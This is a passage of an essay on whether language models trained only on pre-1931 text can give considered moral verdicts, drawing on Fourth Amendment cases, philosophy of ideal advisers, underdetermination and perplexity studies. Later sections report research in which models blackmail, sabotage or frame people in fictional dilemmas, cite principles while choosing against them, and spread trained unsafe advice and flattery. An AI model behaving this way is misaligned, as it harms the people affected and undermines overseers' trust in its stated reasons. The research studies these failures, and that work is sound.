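Olmstead lost by five votes to four. The five judges in the majority thought the tap was not an unconstitutional search, and three of the dissenters thought it was. The other dissenter, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, was not prepared to say that the Fourth Amendment covered the case. He dissented because wiretapping was a crime in Washington State, and he thought the government should not profit from its own agents' crimes.

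There was much less disagreement on other points. The government conceded that if the tapping was a search, it was an unreasonable one, and reported that the Prohibition Unit disclaimed the practice. Brandeis listed 26 states that made it a crime to intercept telegraph or telephone messages. So a good many Americans in 1928 had already decided that listening in was wrong, though the Supreme Court was divided on whether an old principle forbade it. All of this happened before talkie's cutoff, so the model could draw on fairly settled opinion if it condemned a man for secretly listening to his neighbour's calls. But if someone asked it whether listening in amounts to searching a house, either answer would have respectable support from the period.

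### How later judges answered

Congress outlawed wiretapping in 1934, according to Milestone Documents' *Louis D. Brandeis*, but the Court took another 33 years to abandon Taft's reasoning. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had fixed a recording device to the outside of a public telephone booth where a man was passing on betting information. Justice Potter Stewart wrote for the majority that the amendment "protects people, not places", and that someone who shuts the door and pays for the call may assume that nobody is listening in. Justice John Harlan added a two-part test, which later courts took up. The person must have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable.

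Only Justice Hugo Black dissented. He granted that nobody in 1791 could have imagined a wiretap. But eavesdropping, or standing under the eaves of a house to overhear private talk, was an ancient practice that English common law treated as a nuisance. The amendment's framers knew about it and did not mention it, so Black concluded that they had chosen not to forbid it.

Brandeis compared the tapped call to an opened letter and concluded that the tap was unconstitutional, while Black compared it to a listener under the window and concluded that it was constitutional. People in 1791 knew both practices well. The wordings of the widower's case diverge for the same reason, but Brandeis and Black were experienced judges with months to prepare and opponents to answer, and they still could not agree on the comparison.

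In *Katz*, Stewart relied partly on the vital role that the public telephone had come to play in private communication. Only people who had lived with telephones for decades could have given that reason. So although the decision may look like the one that the people of 1791 would have reached with better information, it is also evidence of how a technology changes the people who judge it.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court tried to hold something else constant. In 1992, two agents in Oregon pointed a thermal camera at Danny Kyllo's home from a car across the street. The garage roof and a side wall were unusually warm, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana, and a later search found more than 100 plants. The Court decided by five votes to four that using the camera was itself a search.

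In the majority opinion, Scalia aimed to preserve the "degree of privacy against government" that people had when the amendment was adopted. He had no expected application to follow, because nobody in 1791 had a view about thermal cameras. Under his rule, agents conduct a search when they use a device that is not in general public use to learn something about the inside of a home that they could once have learned only by entering it. Justice John Paul Stevens replied that the camera had measured only the outside of the house. He argued that heat leaving a building enters the public domain, like smells from a kitchen, and that a neighbour might notice snow melting faster on one part of the roof.

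Keeping the amount of protection constant is an attractive way to apply a value to a new situation, because it does not depend on whether the old words fit. But someone still has to decide what to measure. Scalia counted every detail of a home as private, while Stevens thought most people would not care who knew how warm their roof was.

Stevens called the exception for devices in general use perverse, because people would lose protection just as the threat to their privacy spread. Harlan's test has a similar weakness, since what society considers reasonable depends on what it has become used to. If people start to find it normal for a companion app to record what they confide in it, the practice will eventually pass a test of this kind.

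### When an era has no single verdict

The judges in *Olmstead* belonged to the same profession, read the same briefs and interpreted the same constitutional text, yet they disagreed. The people of an era may have no shared verdict on something new, even when they have studied it carefully.

Fallon (2021), in *The Chimerical Concept of Original Public Meaning*, makes a stronger claim about constitutional texts. Some of their meaning is beyond dispute, for example that each state gets two senators. But the founding generation often disagreed about what a clause meant. In those cases, Fallon argues, historians can find out who believed what, but there is no further fact about what the clause "really" meant to the public, so more evidence could not reveal one. Fallon also knows of no originalist who has worked out how to count the informed citizens of the past and settle their disagreements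 by numbers.

Solum, who defends originalism, thinks the evidence often does reveal a fairly definite meaning. But the two hold similar views on expected applications. Individuals expected different things, many had no expectation about most issues, and there is no agreed method for combining these states of mind.

A frozen model's output can hide this disagreement. Suppose a researcher asks talkie a question 100 times and gets "yes" 60 times. The 60% measures how probable "yes" is after that particular prompt, not what share of people in 1930 would have agreed. The people who published in 1930 were also not a fair sample of those alive. Reporting both answers, with the reasons for each, would represent the period more faithfully. If a model trained on *Olmstead* and the arguments around it had returned Taft's answer every time, it would have been consistent but would still have misrepresented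 its era.

### Ideal advisers

Perhaps Taft and Brandeis disagreed only because at least one of them lacked some fact or had not thought hard enough. Several philosophers have tried to describe a judgment without these defects, and their accounts are the most exact definitions available of a considered verdict.

In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means, roughly, that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how each person involved would feel, has no personal stake or favourites, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Because the observer belongs to no particular era, Firth's account is about what is right and gives no special place to what people in 1930 valued.

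Peter Railton's version, in "Moral Realism" (1986), starts from a particular person. Lonnie, a traveller, feels ill and craves milk, but doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he knew all about his body and made no errors of reasoning, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. For Railton, what is good for someone is what this improved version of him would want him to want in his actual situation.

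Michael Smith applied a similar idea to reasons for action in the 1990s, and explained why the ideal self should be an adviser rather than an example to copy. A man who has just lost a humiliating game of squash is tempted to hit his opponent with the racket. A perfectly rational version of him would cross the court and shake hands. But the actual man may lose control if he goes near his opponent, so the rational version would advise him to leave.

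By analogy, the considered verdict of 1930 is the advice that fully informed people from 1930 would give. For the widower, full information would include how such friendships affect people over many years and whether the machine feels anything. Nobody has that information yet, so even people today can only give a provisional verdict.

A more basic objection is that the informed adviser is no longer a person of the era. Connie Rosati and David Sobel raised versions of it against these accounts in the mid-1990s. Knowing what a way of life is like may require having lived it, and living it changes the person. One of Sobel's examples is an Amish person who has never known any other life. Someone who has experienced many other lives cannot also know what it is like to live that one without knowing the alternatives, so no adviser can have all the relevant knowledge at once.

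The objection is especially damaging to the use of frozen models. To know vividly what it is like to confide in a chatbot, a man from 1930 would have to confide in one, probably for months. He would then have had the same exposure that casts doubt on today's judges. He would also need to understand modern marriage, medicine and old age to see why people use chatbots, and by then he might reason much like anyone else in 2026.

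Smith has a possible reply, because he thinks fully rational people would converge on the same desires wherever they started. If so, 1930 does have a considered verdict, but it is the same as that of 2026, so there is little reason to start with 1930. If people would not converge, the verdict depends on their original values, as the users of a frozen model hope, but it may also depend on the order in which they learn things. Someone who first hears how the company makes its money may judge the widower's machine differently from someone who first sees him laugh at its jokes, and nothing about 1930 makes either order the correct one.

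A more modest ideal avoids part of the difficulty by informing people from 1930 the way a trial informs jurors, through testimony rather than experience. They would receive an accurate account of what the machine does, what it costs and how its users have fared, and then argue about it for a few weeks. They would not be fully informed, but they would still be recognisably people of 1930. Someone in the present would have to write the account, and their choice of what to include could influence the verdict.

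### What a text predictor can answer

A base model learns to continue text, so at best it gives something close to a first reaction, meaning what a writer of the period would probably have written after reading a description of the case. Even that is an extrapolation when the period's texts contain no such descriptions. A printed reaction may also differ from a private one.

A questioner can ask for something closer to a considered verdict by changing the kind of document the model has to continue. Instead of a letter to the editor from a reader who has just heard of the machine, the prompt might open the report of a commission that studied it for five years and interviewed its users. The report would probably be calmer and more qualified, but no commission studied the machine, so the model would be reproducing how such reports usually sound. A more capable model might do more than imitate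 the tone. Old text contains many records of people thinking a matter through, such as judges' opinions and accounts of religious conversion, and predicting those well may require some grasp of how people of the period reasoned. However, training can check that grasp only on questions those people considered.

Most people who want a pre-AI judge want the considered verdict, meaning the opinion of people who understand the machine but have not been changed by using it. If a 1930 model's responses expressed shock at any machine that speaks, that would not help show whether today's raters have become too tolerant of flattery, because people could have got over the shock without their judgment getting worse.

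An implication of the era's principles is less than readers want, but they can check it. If a model's output includes the objection that a flatterer gives a man a false idea of himself, a reader can look for that reason in books from before 1931 and see whether writers of the time relied on it in other cases. The reader then has to decide whether it is also grounds to condemn the widower's machine, and chatbots may already have influenced the reader's sense of what counts as flattery.

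## Why old text may not settle the new verdict

A reader who applies the old complaint about flatterers to the widower's machine has to decide what made flattery bad, and the old texts may support more than one answer. Training a model on those texts doesn't remove that choice. The model could reproduce every judgment that writers made before 1931, and its training might still contain nothing that favours one verdict on the machine over another.

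1. Many different ways of valuing things agree with every judgment in the old text.
2. Some of them disagree about the new case.
3. A trained model returns an answer to the new case anyway.
4. The old judgments did not select that answer, because they fit its rivals equally well. Some tendency of the learner selected it, such as the way its training method settles on one of many equally good fits.

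Philosophers call this underdetermination. If the steps hold, a verdict can be arbitrary even if the model has learned its era perfectly, and more text of the same kind won't help.

The first two steps are true of many practical systems. Developers normally test a model on examples held back from its training, and treat models with equal scores as interchangeable. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows that such models can behave very differently in use, citing examples from medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of patients' risks. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring the problem by counting the ways to fit the training data that lead to different predictions on unfamiliar data. The larger that number, the more the result depends on arbitrary choices and chance. In medicine, somebody eventually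 discovers the failure by learning what happened to the patient, but nobody will discover a wrong verdict about the widower that way.

### Grue and quus

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of the puzzle in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). It uses a future date, say 1 January 2030. A thing is "grue" if someone observes it before that date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", but the grue rule predicts that emeralds first examined in 2031 will be blue. Examining more emeralds before 2030 doesn't help us choose between the rules, since each one fits both.

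"Grue" sounds contrived because its definition mentions a date, but someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman's own answer was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in successful predictions for a very long time, whereas they have never used "grue" in any.

Saul Kripke's 1982 version is about meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it using a man who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57. He adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he has always meant "quus", a function that matches addition when the numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so to go on as before he should answer 5. All his past sums fit this suggestion. If he appeals to a general instruction for adding that he learned at school, the sceptic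 can reinterpret its words in the same way. Kripke thought the suggestion was wild, but he could find no fact about the man's past that refuted it.

Goodman's puzzle is about evidence, since emeralds will have some colour in 2031 whichever rule people prefer. Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact about which rule a person was following. Both doubts apply to what people valued in 1930. They may have valued their friends mainly for caring about them, even though the surviving text doesn't show it. Or they may never have settled what they valued in a friend, because they never had to.

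Kripke's solution depends on other speakers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that we can judge that a woman means green by "green" if her use of the word agrees with ours. People in 1930 could correct each other's use of "conversation" for a telephone call, but they never had the chance to do so for a chatbot, and they can't correct a model now.

The widower's case is harder than either puzzle in one respect, because common sense doesn't settle it. Nobody seriously expects blue emeralds, so we can reject "grue" in practice even if philosophers can't say why. But "a friend is good to have because of his company" and "a friend is good to have because he cares" are both sensible beliefs.

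### An example with two features

A small calculation shows how a learner ends up with a verdict that its data did not supply. Suppose a model scores each possible companion with

$$V = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

where $x_1$ is 1 if the companion gives company, meaning that it listens, answers and remembers, and $x_2$ is 1 if it has feelings. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are how much each feature counts. In this simplified 1930, everything that gives company also has feelings. A friend is (1, 1), and writers of the time rate a friend at 1. An empty chair is (0, 0), and they rate it at 0.

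The friend gives the equation $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, and the chair gives 0 = 0, which doesn't constrain the weights. Adding more friends only repeats the first equation, however many there are. A machine that provides company but has no feelings is (1, 0), so its value is $w_1$, which could be any number under that equation.

| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | What counts | Friend | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Company alone | 1 | 1 |
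| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both equally | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | Feelings alone | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | Feelings, and an imitation is worse than nothing | 1 | −0.5 |

A learner still has to finish training with some pair of weights. Many methods tend toward the smallest weights that fit, usually measured by $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. Replacing $w_2$ with $1 - w_1$ gives $w_1^2 + (1 - w_1)^2$, which is smallest when $w_1$ is 0.5. This minimum-norm learner therefore returns 0.5, which rates the machine half as good as a friend. That verdict comes from the method's tendency toward small weights, and nobody in 1930 held it, though it looks like a wise compromise.

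Ordinary step-by-step training gives the same result if both weights start at zero. Each correction is proportional to the example's features, and a friend has both equally, so both weights rise by the same amount until they add up to 1. If they start unequal, the gap between them stays the same. A random start at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and a start at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8). The machine is worth 0.7 in one run and 0.2 in the other, although both models learned the same text without error.

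The machine's value also depends on the units. If the programmer records feelings as 0 or 2 instead of 0 or 1, the equation becomes $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$. The smallest weights that satisfy it are 0.2 and 0.4, so the machine's value falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

A careful statistician would report that the data do not determine $w_1$. Training a model to predict the next word does not by itself make it report this, so the user sees a fluent answer without that caveat.

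Real models have billions of weights and nobody chooses their features by hand, so the example proves nothing about talkie. It also assumes that no old case separates company from feelings, and a single such case would change the result. Take an old friend who has grown slightly deaf, with features (0.9, 1). If writers rated his company at 0.95, this time the text itself fixes $w_1$ at 0.5. But a rating of 0.97 would make it 0.3, and a rating of 0.93 would make it 0.7. Human judgments are nowhere near that precise. To settle the machine's value, the old text must contain cases in which company and feelings differ widely.

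### When two goals fit the training

Researchers first demonstrated the problem in trained agents with a simple video game, CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same rewards in training as getting the coin, and the agent had learned to go right. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

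More variety in training reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. So the separating cases don't have to resemble the new case closely, at least in a game that scores every attempt without error.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran the closest equivalent with language models. They invented a job in which the model chooses one of five ships for a trading run. They trained one copy of a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both copies on 8,192 examples of the same kind, in which the charter and profit always led to the same ship. In tests where the two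 conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the second chose the most profitable ship 92 percent of the time.

In the formula, the examples fixed only the sum of the weights, and the earlier reading fixed how that sum was divided among them. This weakens the fourth step of the argument. The old judgments about friends may not select a verdict on the machine, but the rest of the era's writing, on loneliness, servants, pets or prayer, still could. That verdict would then depend on what people valued.

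The effect was fragile, though. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive, the charter model's rate fell from 90 to 13 percent and the profit model's from 92 to 46 percent. In conversation, the altered charter model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. Post-training could similarly weaken what a vintage model learned from old text, because a few examples that reflect present-day judgment might outweigh much of that text. The comparison is loose, since a vintage model is first trained only on old text, whereas these models were trained on the charter late, after mostly unrelated material. But the result is a reason to check what a model's post-training contained before questioning the model, and not to trust its account of its own principles.

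### Extending a value to a changed world

Stuart Armstrong, a British AI safety researcher, and his colleagues have tried to solve the problem directly. They call it "model splintering" when the concepts an agent learned stop fitting the world it is in. For example, the concept of company, in the sense of companionship, splintered when machines began to provide part of it. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) defines the remedy, concept extrapolation, as taking a concept beyond its original scope, and value extrapolation as doing this for a value, a preference or a goal.

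*CoinRun* (2023) reports a success with this approach. After the usual training, an agent named ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) continued learning in levels where the coin had moved. It learned to pursue the coin even though it got no information about rewards in those levels. The new levels were useful because, unlike the old ones, they put the coin and the end of the level in different places.

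*Concept Extrapolation* treats continued learning after deployment as essential, so its method won't work for a frozen model. A questioner can give the model some of the same information by describing the new world in the prompt, but the wording can itself determine the verdict, as it may in the three versions of the widower's case.

### Do people and models favour the same simple rules?

People face underdetermination all the time and mostly don't notice. A child who has seen a few dogs applies the word correctly to the next one, without considering that "dog" might apply to these animals only until Thursday. People seem to favour simple rules, and so do trained models, at least by some measures of simplicity. If they favour the same rules, a model that fills a gap in the 1930 text may fill it as a person of 1930 would have. The verdict would still depend on the model's tendencies, but the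 people it is supposed to represent would share them.

Preferring the simplest rule works for "grue" and for much of ordinary language. It fails in the two-feature example because two rules tie for simplest. "Only company counts" and "only feelings count" each use one feature, but the first gives the machine 1 and the second gives it 0. Kripke also considered simplicity as an answer to his sceptic and rejected it.

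Simple rules can also be wrong. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of solving a problem in stages. One model had access to all its earlier working at every stage, and the other only to what the current stage needed. The first could learn the correct method, but it could also fit its training data by relying on material from outside the current stage. Training favoured this shortcut because it was simpler, but it failed when the outside material changed.

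The experiments in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) had a more encouraging result. The researchers trained models on patterns in which each symbol always played the same role, so a model could succeed either by learning the rule or by memorising which symbol went where. They then tested the models with the roles reversed. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 symbols failed, while models with larger vocabularies succeeded. The larger vocabularies contained no example that ruled out memorising, but they presumably made it harder than learning the rule.

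A vintage model was trained on text about a wide variety of friends, so by the same logic it should be more likely to learn something general about friendship than to memorise a list of approved friends. But that variety doesn't help it choose between two general rules, as the widower's case requires.

Different models seem to organise values alike. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, recorded the internal activity associated with 66 values, such as honesty, in several models from two families. They compared which values lay close together in each model. The average correlation between models was 0.84, where 1 would mean the same ordering. So models' tendencies vary less than the random starts in the example suggest. But all these models learned from modern text. Agreement among models also isn't evidence that they agree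 with people in 1930, because vintage models could share a tendency that no person ever had.

Goodman's entrenchment offers more hope than simplicity does, because the text records which words people relied on. A model can learn to prefer "green" from millions of sentences that use the word and none that use "grue", so it doesn't need that preference built in. The extension of "conversation" to telephone calls is similar evidence, though those calls were still between people, who have feelings.

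### Reasons as well as verdicts

The two-feature learner is trained only on ratings. A model trained on old books also learns from the reasons people gave for valuing their friends, and those reasons can distinguish between features that always occur together. If someone wrote a letter in 1890 thanking a friend for grieving with them, the thanks were for the friend's feelings, even though the friend also listened and answered.

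*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues more generally that many human values are means to others, so they are not an irreducibly complicated list. If we know that Miriam doesn't want the flu and expects a vaccination to prevent it, we can infer that she will value the vaccination, even if we have never seen her choose one. In the same way, if we know that people in 1930 wanted a friend's visits as a sign that he cared, we can infer what they would think of visits from something that doesn't care.

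At least one writer before 1931, the American philosopher William James, considered almost exactly the missing case. In a footnote to *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), he imagined an "automatic sweetheart", a body without a soul that laughs, talks, blushes and nurses a man just as a living woman would. James wrote that certainly nobody would regard her as a full equivalent, because "our egoism craves above all things inward sympathy and recognition". He added that people value outward treatment mainly as an expression of the consciousness they believe is behind it.

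The footnote is a data point at (1, 0). "Not a full equivalent" means $w_1$ is less than 1. If outward treatment matters mainly as an expression of something else, $w_2$ is larger than $w_1$, so $w_1$ is below 0.5. James does not say whether it is 0.4 or 0, so the machine could be a poor friend or no friend at all. He used the example to show why a universe without God would leave believers dissatisfied even if matter did everything God does, not to examine companionship for its own sake. His answer also concerns what a man would want, which leaves open whether a company that sells him such a machine has wronged him.

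The footnote may have very little influence on a model's verdict, because it is one paragraph in a technical work of philosophy, and a corpus the size of talkie's contains many pages in which people are glad of someone to talk to. Still, the footnote shows that a questioner should search the old text before concluding that it doesn't address the situation. If a model reaches James's verdict and gives his reason, a researcher can document a link between that verdict and the period.

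There is good evidence that reasons help trained values carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to stop Anthropic's Claude models from sometimes blackmailing, sabotaging or framing people in fictional dilemmas. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent. More surprisingly, a much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant advised users about their dilemmas, but never faced one itself, did equally well, so the model had learned something that applied well outside the situations in its training.

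Those reasons were unusually consistent because the team had Claude rewrite each answer to match Anthropic's written constitution for the model. Without this step, the rate was 19 percent. Nobody edited the literature of 1930 for consistency. Taft and Brandeis gave excellent reasons for opposite verdicts, and a model trained on both has learned both sets of reasons.

The ship experiments by Baines and colleagues also suggest that principles carry over less well than examples. Their charter had seven clauses. In one version, the final examples demonstrated five clauses, and the other two appeared only in documents the model had read earlier. The larger of two models followed those two clauses 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had never read the charter. For the smaller model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The gain shrank further when the documents only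 described the two clauses, without examples of dispatchers applying them. Old moral writing often states a principle for all cases but illustrates it with a few familiar ones, so a model may learn its unillustrated implications worst.

In another version, Baines and colleagues rewarded a model for its choices while it reasoned in writing. The model sometimes quoted charter phrases it had seen only in the documents, then chose the more profitable ship anyway. A vintage model asked to complete "because" will also give a reason, but that reason may not be what led to the verdict.

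### Where the candidates agree

The underdetermination argument applies only to cases on which the candidate rules disagree, and they agree on many new cases. Video calls did not exist in 1930, but a friend on a video call has the features (1, 1), and every pair of weights that fits the old text rates the call at 1. The forged letter written with a language model is similar. Old writers may have condemned forgery because it is a lie, because it takes money or because it abuses a family's trust, but the swindler's letter does all three, so the verdict doesn't depend on which reason mattered most.

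Some conclusions may be safe even when the candidates disagree. Suppose the widower's machine also empties his bank account, and that old text clearly fixes the weight for theft at −3. The machine's total value is then $w_1 - 3$. If $w_1$ lies between 0 and 1, the total lies between −3 and −2, so the verdict is negative even though the exact figure is still arbitrary. A questioner can use this by asking for comparisons. For example, a machine that flatters the widower and cheats him is clearly worse than one that only flatters him, whatever the value of company without feelings.

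It is hard to know in advance which cases are safe. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that new technology splits concepts into meanings that nobody had needed to distinguish. A system trained to be transparent learns to explain its reasoning clearly, but a clear explanation can misrepresent how the system reached its answer, so "transparency" could mean either clarity or accuracy. "Consent" splits in the same way, into explicit approval and approval that a relationship with a machine has not influenced. The widower explicitly agreed to pay his monthly fee, and the questioner wants to know, in part, whether he also consented in the second sense.

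*The Specification Trap* adds that retraining on new human preferences won't solve the problem, because people express those preferences in the old vocabulary. This seems too strong. People do invent words for new distinctions, as doctors did with "brain death", although a frozen model can't take part in that process.

The two-feature example makes the fork look easy to find because it names both features at the start. Anyone in 2026 can name them, since chatbots have separated them, but other features may still be unnoticed. Everyone who kept a man company in 1930 could also get tired of him, have a life elsewhere and stop coming. If a friend's visit was valuable partly because he might have stayed away, the machine's company lacks that too, and a restatement that mentions feelings would still miss it.

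### How a narrow lesson spreads

The experiments on ships and dilemmas tested whether an intended lesson carried over to new cases. Sometimes much more carries over than anyone intended. In late 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a modern language model, which means they trained it a little further on a small set of examples, in this case only outdated nineteenth-century bird names. Afterwards the model often answered as if it were still the nineteenth century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. When asked about recent inventions, for example, it named the electric telegraph. The researchers called this weird generalization.

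The bird names fit at least two rules, "use old names for birds" and "write as a person of the nineteenth century would", and training produced the broader one. A model seems to learn what kind of author writes a text as well as what the text contains. This is encouraging for frozen models, because one with a coherent picture of an author of 1930 can draw on it in cases that no such author described. But bird names have no bearing on how anyone should live, and training on them still changed the answers to unrelated questions. A vintage model's verdicts might likewise be skewed by irrelevant material in its post-training. For example, talkie's post-training included etiquette manuals, so it might picture the author as someone who writes them.

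Later work has found regularities in how far such lessons spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they then gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. The two rates followed a simple relation,

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

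where each $p$ is the share of unsafe answers and $\Phi^{-1}$ is a standard transformation that stretches out rates close to 0 and 100 percent. The slope $\beta$ measures how strongly an increase on the trained subject carries over. Models of different sizes and makers fell close to the same line. However, the slope for home repairs was 0.63 when the researchers changed only the first three of a model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and 0.37 when they changed only the last three. Excessive flattery was different. It spread to every subject they tested about as strongly as it took hold in the original one, whichever layers they changed.

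The learner's contribution can be orderly and predictable and still have nothing to do with anyone's values. For example, the early layers spread a bad habit further than the late ones, and no fact about medicine or home repairs explains why.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found that the standing instruction accompanying each training example also affects how widely a learned habit spreads. They taught models habits, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 instructions. When the instruction was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread to conversations under other instructions. Habits taught under some of the more unusual instructions appeared only under those instructions. Across 120 trained models, habits spread further when the instruction put the model in a state close to its normal one. For one of the two models they used, the correlation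 between distance from the normal state and how closely the habit was confined to its training instruction was 0.72. The same moral lesson could therefore affect all of a vintage model's verdicts or very few of them, depending on which instruction its builders paired with the examples.

In Anthropic's work on dilemmas, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when a model's moral training doesn't cover a situation, the model relies on expectations from its general training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the problem. A model whose training text ends in 1930 might similarly rely on *Frankenstein*.

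A reader also can't easily predict from the meaning of a value what else will change when a model is trained on it. Liu and colleagues trained models on one value at a time, 49 in all, and measured how the training shifted each model's behaviour on the others. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted these shifts, with a correlation of 0.05. Measurements of the models' internal activity did better, at 0.45, but a perfect method of this kind would have reached about 0.89. Sincerity and loyalty may therefore seem closely related in a 1930 essay without being closely linked in a model trained on it.

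## How far prediction decays after the cutoff

Researchers have scored models on how well they predict text from after their training period, because those predictions can be checked against what people wrote after 1930, while a verdict on the widower's machine can't be checked against a known right answer. The predictions get worse after the cutoff. Whether moral judgments also get worse is a separate question, and the evidence on it is indirect.

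### Surprisal, perplexity and bits per byte

The basic measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to a piece of text. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/4 has 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1 has 0 bits. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) points out that the term has only its technical meaning from information theory, though the name suggests an emotion.

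The surprisal of a passage is the sum over its tokens. Longer passages have more of it, so researchers divide by length:

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *B* the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text. An ordinary English letter or space takes one byte. Perplexity, an older measure, divides by the number of tokens instead and then reverses the logarithm:

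$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Suppose a 1930 model reads "He posted the" and gives the next word, "letter", a probability of 1/4 and the word after it, "home", a probability of 1/16. These predictions total 2 + 4 = 6 bits, and the two words take up 12 bytes with their spaces, which makes 0.5 bits per byte. If each word is one token, the average is 3 bits per token and the perplexity is 2³ = 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. If "video" replaces "letter" with a probability of 1/1024, and "home" stays at 1/16, the total rises to 14 bits over 11 bytes, or about 1.27 bits per byte, and the perplexity rises to 128.

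Perplexity depends on how a model's tokenizer splits text, so bits per byte is a fairer way to compare models with different tokenizers. For Chinese, researchers use bits per character.

### Decay over months and years

In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues trained pairs of models on equal amounts of text. One model in each pair learned only from articles up to September 2017, while the other's training text included articles from 2018 and 2019. The researchers then tested both models on other articles from those two years. The older model's perplexity was 6 percent higher on one news collection (22.45 versus 21.11), 8 percent higher on scientific abstracts and 16 percent higher on a larger news collection. The gap widened as the test articles got later.

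The older model did worst on names and numbers, and its predictions decayed faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. On 287 words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", its perplexity was about 110, five times its overall perplexity. A model with 60 percent more parameters predicted everything somewhat better, but its predictions decayed just as fast.

Social media changes quickly too. In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) updated a model with new tweets every three months and tested each version on tweets from other periods. They scored it with a variant of perplexity in which the model guesses one hidden token at a time from the words on both sides, and higher is worse. The score rose by almost 10 percent after a year. The version from early 2020 did 13.7 percent worse on tweets from the end of 2021 than on tweets from its own quarter.

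Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, finetuned copies of a modern model, each on text from a single year. Performance fell roughly linearly as the gap between training year and test year grew, at a rate that depended on the task. With their largest model, each year of distance worsened perplexity on news by about 0.5 percent and lowered the score for telling Republican politicians' tweets from Democratic ones by nearly 8 percent. When they repeated the news experiment by month, they found a seasonal pattern, with a model trained on one January's news doing relatively well on news from other Januaries. The number of years since the cutoff is therefore only a rough guide to how unfamiliar a text will be.

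### Decay over a century

These experiments cover only a few years, and their linear trends don't hold over a century. Levine and colleagues measured talkie's bits per byte, by decade, on nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the New York Times feature "On This Day". The figure rose after the 1930 cutoff, most steeply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Perhaps public life by 1970 already differed so much from the training data that another thirty years of change made events little harder to predict.

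Luo and colleagues tested several vintage models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. They put each event after the words "What do you think about the following event" and scored only the description and the year. The table includes three smaller vintage models, GPT-1900, Mr. Chatterbox and TimeCapsuleLLM, and one modern model, Meta's Llama-3.1.

| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte before cutoff | Bits per byte after cutoff | Ratio |
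|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| GPT-1900, base | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.671 | 2.254 | 1.35 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
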